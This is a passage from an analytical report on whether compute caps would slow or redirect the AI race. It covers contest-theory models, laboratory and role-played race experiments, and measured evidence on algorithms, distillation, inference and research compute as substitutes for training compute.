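| Value of the prize to the weaker rival | Total spending without a cap | Total spending with a cap of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 28 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 48 |
| 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 80 | 72 | 48 |
| 100 | 100 | 48 |

Under Che and Gale's formulas, a cap of 24 raises spending only if the prize is worth between 48 and 60 to the weaker rival. Below 48, an even chance of winning is worth less than 24 to that rival. Above 60, the rivals would already spend so much without a cap that it mostly restrains them. The leading American laboratories, whose best models score about the same, probably resemble the bottom rows more than the second. If so, a common cap on them alone would reduce spending. The gap between American and Chinese laboratories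 is wider, so a common cap could do more to level that contest, though nobody has measured what winning is worth to either side.

If a cap of 24 applies only to the weaker rival, the stronger one can make sure of winning by spending slightly more than 24, and expected total spending falls to about 21. American export controls on chips resemble this case, since they restrict the side that already has less compute. But *Allocation Games with Caps* (Hart, 2016) finds that some unequal caps raise total effort significantly.

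### When rivals can exceed the cap at a cost

Che and Gale assume that nobody can exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, object that real caps are rarely so rigid. The University of Oregon, for example, kept to the strict rules on recruiting student athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room to attract them. In Kaplan and Wettstein's version of the model, a rival can exceed the cap, but at a higher cost, because it either risks a penalty or has to use less efficient methods.

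If both rivals face the same costs, such a cap changes neither their total expected spending nor their chances of winning. Whoever spends more still wins, so each rival chooses how much to spend as it did before. The cap only reduces how much progress that spending produces. Suppose in the contest with prizes of 100 and 50, each unit of progress costs 1 up to a cap of 15 and 2 beyond it. The rivals still spend 37.5 between them on average, but their combined progress falls from 37.5 to about 28.

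In their reply, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) accept this result for rivals with equal costs. But they show that a cap with a way around it can still raise total spending if one rival has lower costs than the other. This happens after what they call an "equalizing shift", which makes it more expensive for the stronger rival to match what the weaker one can do with a given amount of spending.

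For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 to both rivals. The most progress the weaker one could afford would cost it 100 but the stronger one only 50. Expected total spending is then 50. If a cap forces the stronger rival to use more expensive methods, so that the same progress costs it 70, expected total spending rises to 70.

Che and Gale explain how a cap could have this effect when rivals combine money with effort. A lobbyist who is relatively good at raising money relies more on it, so a limit on money can constrain that lobbyist but not a weaker fundraiser. Even if the limit constrains both, it constrains the better fundraiser more. Similarly, a company with cheap access to compute would lose more from a common cap on training runs than a company that has always had to economise.

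The effect of a cap also depends on the penalty for exceeding it. In Che and Gale's reply, a fine leaves expected total costs unchanged, even when rivals have unequal costs. A penalty such as imprisonment raises expected total costs because it adds the same burden to both rivals, which shrinks the stronger rival's relative cost advantage.

### Chance, private information and many rivals

The levelling effect depends heavily on the all-pay auction's rule that the higher spender always wins. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that a cap does not raise total spending in a lottery contest, where each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If the prize is worth 100 to the stronger rival and 50 to the weaker one, they spend about 22 and 11 without a cap. A cap of 15 leads the weaker rival to spend about 12, but the total still falls from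 33 to 27.

*Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for contests between several rivals in which a higher bid does not guarantee a win. Someone who wanted to maximise total bids in these contests would set no cap. The company that spends the most does not always build the best model, so in this respect these contests are closer to AI development than an all-pay auction is.

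Rivals may also be unsure how much winning is worth to each other. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, study contestants who know only their own valuations and have no reason beforehand to expect any one rival to be stronger than the others. In this setting, a cap cannot raise the average bid if each extra unit of bid costs the same as the last or less. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a cap can raise the average bid when there are enough contestants.

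Caps still have a levelling effect when rivals have private information, if everyone knows that one rival is probably stronger. Sahuguet (2006), in *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, draws the two rivals' valuations from different ranges and finds that a suitable cap again raises total spending. Rivals with high valuations bid less under the cap, but those with low valuations bid more.

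A regulator may know even less than the rivals do. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) points out that legislators write a rule before they know who will compete under it. If every competitor's valuation comes from the same distribution, a lower cap always reduces expected spending, although it can raise spending in a particular case. The table above shows how both can be true, since the cap of 24 raises spending only for a narrow range of rivals. This result is more reassuring for a law meant to last decades than for a cap on today's AI companies, because regulators already have a rough idea of which companies are ahead.

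The effect of a cap also depends on the number of rivals. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, find that a rigid cap always reduces contestants' total costs when there are many of them. With only two contestants of unequal strength, each faces different competition, and slightly lowering the cap can make the weaker one switch from often spending nothing to always spending the maximum. This doesn't happen in a large contest, where everyone faces almost the same competition. Only a handful of companies are at the AI frontier, so the large-contest result may not apply to them.

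Even with two unequal rivals, people may not respond as the theory predicts. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested a cap like Che and Gale's in a laboratory. Under the cap, weaker players spent more and stronger players spent less, and total spending hardly changed.

### Limiting one activity among several

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, analyse contests in which rivals can improve their chances in more than one way. A researcher who wants to publish a paper, for instance, can work on its content or on its exposition. In their model, each of two rivals has a score f and wins with a probability equal to its share of the combined score. With two activities, the score is

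f = x^a × y^b,

where x and y are the amounts of each activity, and a and b measure how much each one matters. For an AI race, let x be compute and y be work on algorithms. The two are multiplied, so a company that neglects either one scores zero.

If p is the stronger rival's chance of winning, each rival's equilibrium spending on algorithms is

b × prize × p(1 − p).

The last part of this formula is largest when the rivals are evenly matched and shrinks as one pulls ahead. A tight common cap on compute can therefore affect work on algorithms only by changing how evenly matched the rivals are. This leads to Arbatskaya and Mialon's theorem that limiting one activity raises total effort in the others if and only if it reduces the favourite's overall advantage.

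To see how large the effect can be, suppose the prize is 100, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. Company A pays a sixteenth of what company B pays per unit of compute, while work on algorithms costs them the same. A then ends up with 16 times as much compute as B, the ratio ChinaTalk quoted for the leading American and Chinese laboratories, and wins 84% of the time. Each company spends 8.0 on compute and 5.4 on algorithms, so together they spend about 27.

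If a cap cuts compute almost to zero for both, they become evenly matched and each spends 10 on algorithms, nearly twice as much as before. Their total spending still falls to about 20, because they no longer spend much on compute.

Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that limiting an activity reduces total spending unless one rival is far better at it than the other. With the weights used here, a near-ban on compute would raise total spending only if A's cost advantage in compute exceeded about 31 to 1.

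A cap can also unbalance a contest. Suppose B's superiority at algorithms cancels out A's advantage in compute. The companies then start evenly matched, and each spends 10 on algorithms. A near-ban on compute would make B the clear favourite, and spending on algorithms would fall to 5.4 each. To predict redirection, a regulator would therefore need to know which company is best at the activities that remain legal, as well as which is ahead now.

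### The same cap with two kinds of substitute

Arbatskaya and Mialon's theorem depends on how the score combines the two activities. If the score multiplies compute by algorithms, a cap that halves both rivals' compute lowers their scores by the same proportion, so their relative positions stay the same and neither has a new reason to work on algorithms. If algorithms can replace compute, however, the cap gives both rivals a direct reason to shift effort to algorithms.

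The table below compares both possibilities for two equal rivals. The prize is 100, a unit of either activity costs 1, and each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its f. The cap limits each rival's x to 5.

| For each rival | x^0.6 y^0.4, no cap | x^0.6 y^0.4, cap | x + 0.5y, no cap | x + 0.5y, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (x) | 15 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Algorithms (y) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
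| Total spending | 25 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Progress (f) | 12.8 | 6.6 | 25 | 12.5 |

When the activities are multiplied together, the theorem applies. The cap affects both rivals equally, so it does not change the balance of the contest, and each rival's work on algorithms stays at 10. Each rival's total spending falls from 25 to 15 because it buys less compute.

When the activities add, a further unit of f is worth 25/f to a rival. Compute provides that unit at a cost of 1 and algorithms at a cost of 2, so without a cap each rival buys only compute and stops when f reaches 25. Once rivals reach the cap, they can raise f only through algorithms. Each then works on algorithms until 25/f falls to 2, at f = 12.5. Compute provides 5 of this, and 15 units of work on algorithms provide the other 7.5.

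Three quarters of the money that the cap removes from compute moves to algorithms, raising work on algorithms from 0 to 15, yet progress still falls by half. Progress slows almost as much when the two activities multiply each other's effects and no spending moves. Redirected spending alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a cap has slowed the race, and a regulator who saw only the rise in work on algorithms might wrongly conclude that the cap had failed.

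Progress slows less when the substitute is better. If a unit of work on algorithms were 90% as productive as a unit of compute, f would fall only from 25 to 22.5, and each rival would spend 24.4, almost as much as before. If it were 20% as productive or less, nobody would switch, and f would fall to 5.

Equal rivals would both welcome the cap in these examples. Their chances of winning stay even, so each one's expected profit rises from 25 to 35 when the activities multiply and from 25 to 30 when they add. But each would also want to break the agreement, because extra compute just above the cap is worth 3 times its cost when the activities multiply and twice its cost when they add.

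Arbatskaya and Mialon show that this temptation grows as the cap tightens. In the multiplied version, a cap of 1 would make extra compute worth 15 times its cost. So the caps that would slow progress the most need the strictest enforcement.

### What the theory leaves open

Contest theory does not settle whether compute and algorithms are complements (for example, if their contributions multiply) or substitutes (for example, if their contributions add). Algorithmic progress saves compute, which suggests that they are substitutes. But researchers often need large experiments to test new methods, in which case a cap on compute would also slow work on algorithms. The relationship could also change over time if engineers first use existing ideas and then need more compute to find new ones. Only measurements of AI development can show whether multiplying or adding is the more accurate description.

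The theory also cannot show whether a particular cap would level the field, because that depends on the cap's design and the companies it covers. A ceiling slightly above what the weaker companies use would constrain only the leaders. A rule requiring every company to cut its compute by the same percentage would leave a 16-to-1 advantage intact, and in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model it would neither level the contest nor change effort on algorithms. Larsen and Dean's slower scenario limits the share of compute that each company can use for research, which is closer to a percentage cut than to a common ceiling.

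These models also treat the race as a single contest with a fixed prize, whereas AI companies compete repeatedly and keep what they learn. In the example where the activities add, the 15 units of work on algorithms count once and then disappear. Real improvements in algorithms would outlast the cap, so even a cap that halved progress while in force could leave an overhang.

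## Laboratory experiments and simulated races

Laboratory experiments can show whether people in a race behave as the models assume. Researchers pay participants according to how well they do in a simplified race, change a rule for some of them and compare the results. Role-played races, in which people act as companies or governments in a story run by a facilitator, are more realistic but lack a controlled comparison. The main studies of both kinds offer only indirect evidence about redirection, because none limited one way of getting ahead while leaving another open.

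### An AI race between online participants

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han's evolutionary model into an online game in which pairs of strangers acted as rival companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned a player more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

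Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum risk of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
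|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the two higher levels, the players would earn far more if both were careful, but a player who is always careful is easy to beat. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who makes a single Unsafe choice finishes half a step ahead of an always-careful rival and takes the whole prize, with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

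Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded their main predictions. They expected participants to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and attitudes to risk to affect how often people chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were almost equally common at both risk levels. The researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking participants to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but these picks did not predict behaviour in the race.

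The researchers added the 10% risk group after seeing how the first participants played. Unsafe choices were more common in this group, but the difference is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% risk group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

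### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's title refers to findings from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a player with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 70%. In the researchers' planned analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the association is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore only reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout.

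The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step further ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly higher for players who were further ahead. The effect of a lead is also hard to isolate because players can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so many leaders are people who favoured Unsafe from the start.

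Players who began with Unsafe had about 34% higher odds of choosing it later. That association also weakens to marginal significance when the analysis includes both players' last moves and the gap between them. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that all of these results are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

### What copying might mean for a limit

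This experiment did not test a limit on development. Every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, and both players could choose Unsafe in any round. Only the maximum risk varied, and raising it from 60% to 90% made no visible difference. The closest real policy to raising that risk would be a liability rule that makes rushing more costly for the company that wins.

If players choose Unsafe because they have just seen a rival do it, a rule that hid those choices would remove one cause of further risk-taking. The experiment did not test such a rule, since participants could always see their rival's last choice, position and accumulated risk. But hiding choices would also prevent a careful player from showing its restraint, and its rival might then assume it was taking risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, slow detection can make restraint collapse for a similar reason.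 It would probably be safer to prevent the risky choices and let rivals verify that nobody is making them.

### A spending cap in the laboratory

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested Che and Gale's cap with 240 people, mainly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. In each of 40 all-pay auctions, two participants bid for a prize worth 180 to the stronger one and 60 to the weaker one. Some participants could bid up to 200, a limit that in theory restrains no one, while others could bid no more than 29.

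| | Predicted, no effective cap | Predicted, cap of 29 | Observed, no effective cap | Observed, cap of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker player's average bid | 10 | 29 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| Stronger player's average bid | 30 | 29 | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| Total | 40 | 58 | 45.7 | 45.4 |

The cap led weaker players to bid more, but only by about two fifths of the predicted amount. They still bid nothing in 22% of rounds, although bidding the maximum would have earned them more on average. Stronger players cut their bids much more than predicted. Part of the gap between theory and behaviour comes from the design. Theory predicted that everyone would bid the maximum, so any mistake could only lower the total.

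Other attempts to level the contest also had less effect than predicted. With a cap of 53 and a rule that gave the weaker player a five-in-six chance of winning a tie, total spending was predicted to double to about 80. It reached only 52, which is not significantly different from the total without an effective cap. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues concluded in a 2016 draft that caps can raise total spending, but the published version reports no significant increase. The experiment had only six independent groups of players under each rule, so it could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

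As in the AI race experiment, players reacted to what they had just seen, even though their next opponent was usually different. Without an effective cap, when an opponent bid 10 points higher, the stronger player's next bid tended to rise by about 3 points. Under the strict cap, the rise was about 1 point, partly because players had less room to change their bids.

If AI companies behaved like these students, a common cap would make the laggards try harder and the leaders ease off, with little change in total effort. But the students had only one thing to spend on, so the experiment could not show whether rivals under a cap would move their effort to a substitute.

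### Role-played AI races

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policies and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep either decision secret. The teams race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Dice rolls usually help decide whether the resulting system is safe.

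In almost all of the games, the facilitator offered a team that was about to deploy such a system the option of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Lack of knowledge does not explain this, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the teams had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research capacity cheated. The facilitators thought prospects were best in games where teams built trust early and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification.

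When all research was public, the companies in the games almost always ended up racing. But in Gan's model, publishing all findings immediately removes the reason to race. The games do not refute that result, because teams in the games could still switch to secret research.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and increased mistrust. In quite a few games, the side in second place launched an attack, often a cyberattack, to stop the leader from finishing first. The attackers were responding to losing the race rather than to a limit on it. But the attacks suggest that a limit could also redirect competition outside AI development, since a country that cannot catch up by building better AI may turn to theft or sabotage. The formal models do not include this possibility.

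The games are weak evidence of how often any of this would really happen. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which means some of the racing was built in. They also left out sessions of a version introduced in 2023 that includes policies for governing advanced AI. Players of that version may have used limits more often.

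Senior officials have taken part in other exercises, but not in ones about limits on a race. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in which German, Dutch and French policymakers acted as cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises in which a total of 119 participants, including senior officials, responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

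### How well players represent companies and states

Participants in the online race decided alone, in about 20 minutes, for a £2 prize. An AI company's decisions involve managers, engineers, lawyers and investors, take months, and can lose it billions. With more time to study the rules, a company might make fewer simple mistakes than the students who bid nothing when a higher bid would have earned them more. Its behaviour would then be closer to what contest theory predicts, including the levelling effect that was missing from the students' total spending.

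A laboratory setback also harms only the player who suffers it. Real executives might be more careful because an accident could hurt millions of people, or less careful because others would suffer most of the harm. The experiments can therefore suggest which way people respond to a rival or a rule, but the size of the response is unlikely to be the same at AI companies.

Role-players know more about AI but have little to lose. A team that refuses to delay deployment risks only a bad outcome in the game, and refusing may make the game more exciting. The players' choices are better evidence of which moves are available to a company or state than of how likely each move is.

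### An experiment that would test redirection

The contest theory example of two equal rivals could become an experiment with few changes. Each participant would receive 50 points per round. They could keep points or spend them on two methods of making progress, a fast one (compute in the example) and a slow one that is half as productive (work on algorithms). The prize and the rule for winning it would stay the same.

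Researchers would randomly assign pairs to one of three rules. In theory, each player should behave as follows:

| Rule | Spending on fast method | Spending on slow method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| At most 5 points on the fast method | 5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Score of at most 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The two limits should slow progress equally, but only the input limit should push players into the slow method. If players under the input limit spent much less than 15 points on the slow method, redirection would be weaker than theory predicts. If they spent more than 20, their total spending would exceed the 25 points predicted without a limit, which would suggest that the limit intensified the contest. But people in contest experiments often spend more than theory predicts, so their total should be compared with what players who faced no limit actually spent.

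The experiment would need to be larger than the online AI race, which had between 49 and 70 pairs at each level of risk. Researchers would need about 145 pairs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between two rules. They could then hide rivals' choices from half of the pairs to test whether copying depends on seeing those choices. Or they could add a third use of points that lowers the risk of an accident, to test whether players under a cap neglect safety. They could test for an overhang by letting improvements in the slow method carry over from round to round and lifting the cap halfway through.

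## How easily developers can replace limited compute

Contest theory doesn't settle how well AI developers could make up for the compute that a cap takes away, but measurements of past AI development give a partial answer. Developers have several substitutes for a larger training run, and some are cheap, but at the frontier they have so far contributed much less to progress than growth in compute has. Nearly all of these measurements come from years when the leading companies kept buying more compute, so they are only weak evidence of how those companies would behave under a cap.

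### Four substitutes for a larger training run

Better algorithms are the best-studied substitute for compute. Researchers express their value as a compute-equivalent gain. A method with a gain of 3 needs a third of the compute that the old method needed for the same result. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many specialised parts and runs only a few of them for each word. DeepSeek used this design and other new methods in its V3 model, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the 30.8 million hours, on better chips, used to train a Llama model that performed no better. The elevenfold difference is only a rough guide to the value of the methods, because the projects differed in other ways and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

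Developers can also spend more compute on inference. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish between letting a model reason for longer and letting it make many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The developer still has to pick out the right answer, so repeated attempts work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. Substituting inference for training is therefore expensive in a product with millions of customers and more attractive for a few valuable tasks, such as research inside the laboratory. A cap on training compute would not limit inference, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes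 that existing legal thresholds don't limit it either.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Results from distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models show that the saving depends heavily on the test. In the table, AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of advanced science questions.

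| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of its teacher's performance on MATH but lost almost two thirds of it on AIME, so looking only at MATH would overstate how much ability it kept.

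Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it mainly helps weaker companies catch up, and it would help them less if a common rule held back the leaders. Leaders can reduce distillation by keeping their best models private, so a limit on release could prevent distillation that a limit on training would still allow.

Developers can improve an existing model through further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to its successful attempts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, for a time, training models to reason in this way brought gains comparable to much larger pre-training runs (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) at a tiny fraction of the cost. Companies moved towards this cheaper method without a cap, which suggests that they would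 do so under one. But its cost rises as they do more of it, and a cap on all the compute used to develop a model would include this training.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

New algorithms also take compute to develop, because researchers have to test them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how many past innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. He listed 36 pre-training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each method, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including test versions with one component removed, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

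The examples below compare his figures with the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which was roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in published experiments | Relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 2% |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 31% |
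| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | about 50 times |
| Multi-head latent attention, a way to save memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | about 80 times |
| Multi-token prediction, or learning to predict several words at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | about 190 times |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these are more efficient ways to do the same calculations, so researchers only had to check that they ran faster. Such tests can still need a lot of hardware. Testing one method for spreading a model's training over many chips took hardware with the combined speed of about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

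Barnett finds that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The eight-chip limit is much looser than the GPT-2 cap, unless that cap covers only a short period. At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s would complete GPT-2's training in about a week and could do 50 times as much computation in a year.

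Most of the innovations that fit under these caps are old. By Barnett's figures, 17 of the 22 from before 2023 took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, but only 4 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024 did. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. Such a cap would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025.

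DeepSeek had far less compute than its American rivals, but four of its five innovations on the list still took more than 40 times as much compute as training GPT-2.

### Problems with counting innovations

Barnett explains that his figures leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and the earlier research on which each paper builds. They also exclude closed companies such as OpenAI, which may need larger experiments. These omissions make caps look weaker than they are. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to use less. Under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so some innovations that appear to need more compute than the cap allows may still be possible.

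Counting innovations also gives a minor saving the same weight as a breakthrough. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and below 2 for many common refinements. Weighting the innovations by value would not necessarily make caps look more effective, since the transformer was among those that took the least compute to develop. But developers with little compute might have gained much less from it.

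### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much a method's value depends on the amount of compute. They started with an earlier estimate that new algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, they removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text as well as before.

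All the changes tested, including the switch from older designs to the transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a surprisingly small factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 that comes from multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements overlap. Including published estimates for untested methods, the total for small models was still below 100.

But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word after another, it was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets implies a 352-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at that scale. Counting every doubling equally, they attribute 88% of it to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains both depend on scale. They attribute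 72% to the transformer alone, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated its share at about 20%.

If this is right, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers would keep the gains their methods already bring at the permitted size, but those gains would stop growing. New methods that work only in large models would be harder to recognise, since they may look useless in small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their tests. Methods that do not depend on scale cut the compute small models needed by a factor of up to 3.5, while scale-dependent methods made the smallest models worse but helped more as models grew.

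Past rates of algorithmic progress may exaggerate what developers could achieve under a compute cap. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts transformer whose compute budget grows every year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The apparent progress therefore comes from using the same method with more compute.

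The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while the largest Llama 3.1 model has about 14,000 times as many. The 352-fold estimate extrapolates from these small models, so a small error in the trend could change it greatly. The experiments also did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run.

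### What has driven the frontier

Data on released models also suggest that compute has mattered most at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed how 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They estimate that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Over that period, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective.

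Under their equation, a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency would raise a model's score from 50% to about 67%, and a 5,000-fold increase in compute would raise it from 50% to about 95%. If compute had stopped growing, the best models would still have improved, but much less. However, these are correlations from a period when compute was growing fast, and engineers who could not buy more compute might have found better methods sooner.

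Compute matters less below the frontier. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. A fixed cap on training compute would therefore permit more capable models every year. It would hold back the leaders most and give weaker companies time to reach the same limit, which could narrow the gap between them.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

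If a cap also covered experiments, companies could try to compensate with more or better researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means that research labour and compute are good substitutes, while 0 means that extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

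Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This implies an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to pay. If researchers need experiments of that size, the same rise in compute's share gives an estimated elasticity of about 0.

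Suppose a company loses 90% of its research compute, and labour and compute mattered equally beforehand. Under the higher estimate, an elasticity of 2.58, the company could make up for the loss with about 2.5 times as much research labour, but under the lower estimate, an elasticity of 0, no amount of labour would be enough.

AI systems could also supply the extra labour, so how easily labour can replace compute affects how fast recursive self-improvement could go under a compute cap. Theorists have not settled this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and compute for experiments, training and inference as separate possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out bottlenecks in experimental and training compute.

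Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they warn that much of their data is rough. They did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The data also end before AI systems did much research.

### Capping single runs or all research compute

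The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a company's spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on this compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The estimates measure spending rather than computing operations, and experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

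A cap on single runs would not affect most of this work. Halving the compute in each of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have freed about 5% of the research budget, which the company could have used for more experiments. To block the research Barnett studied, such a cap would also have to be far below the compute used for frontier models. The most compute-intensive innovation he studied took less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments, compared with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for frontier models in 2025.

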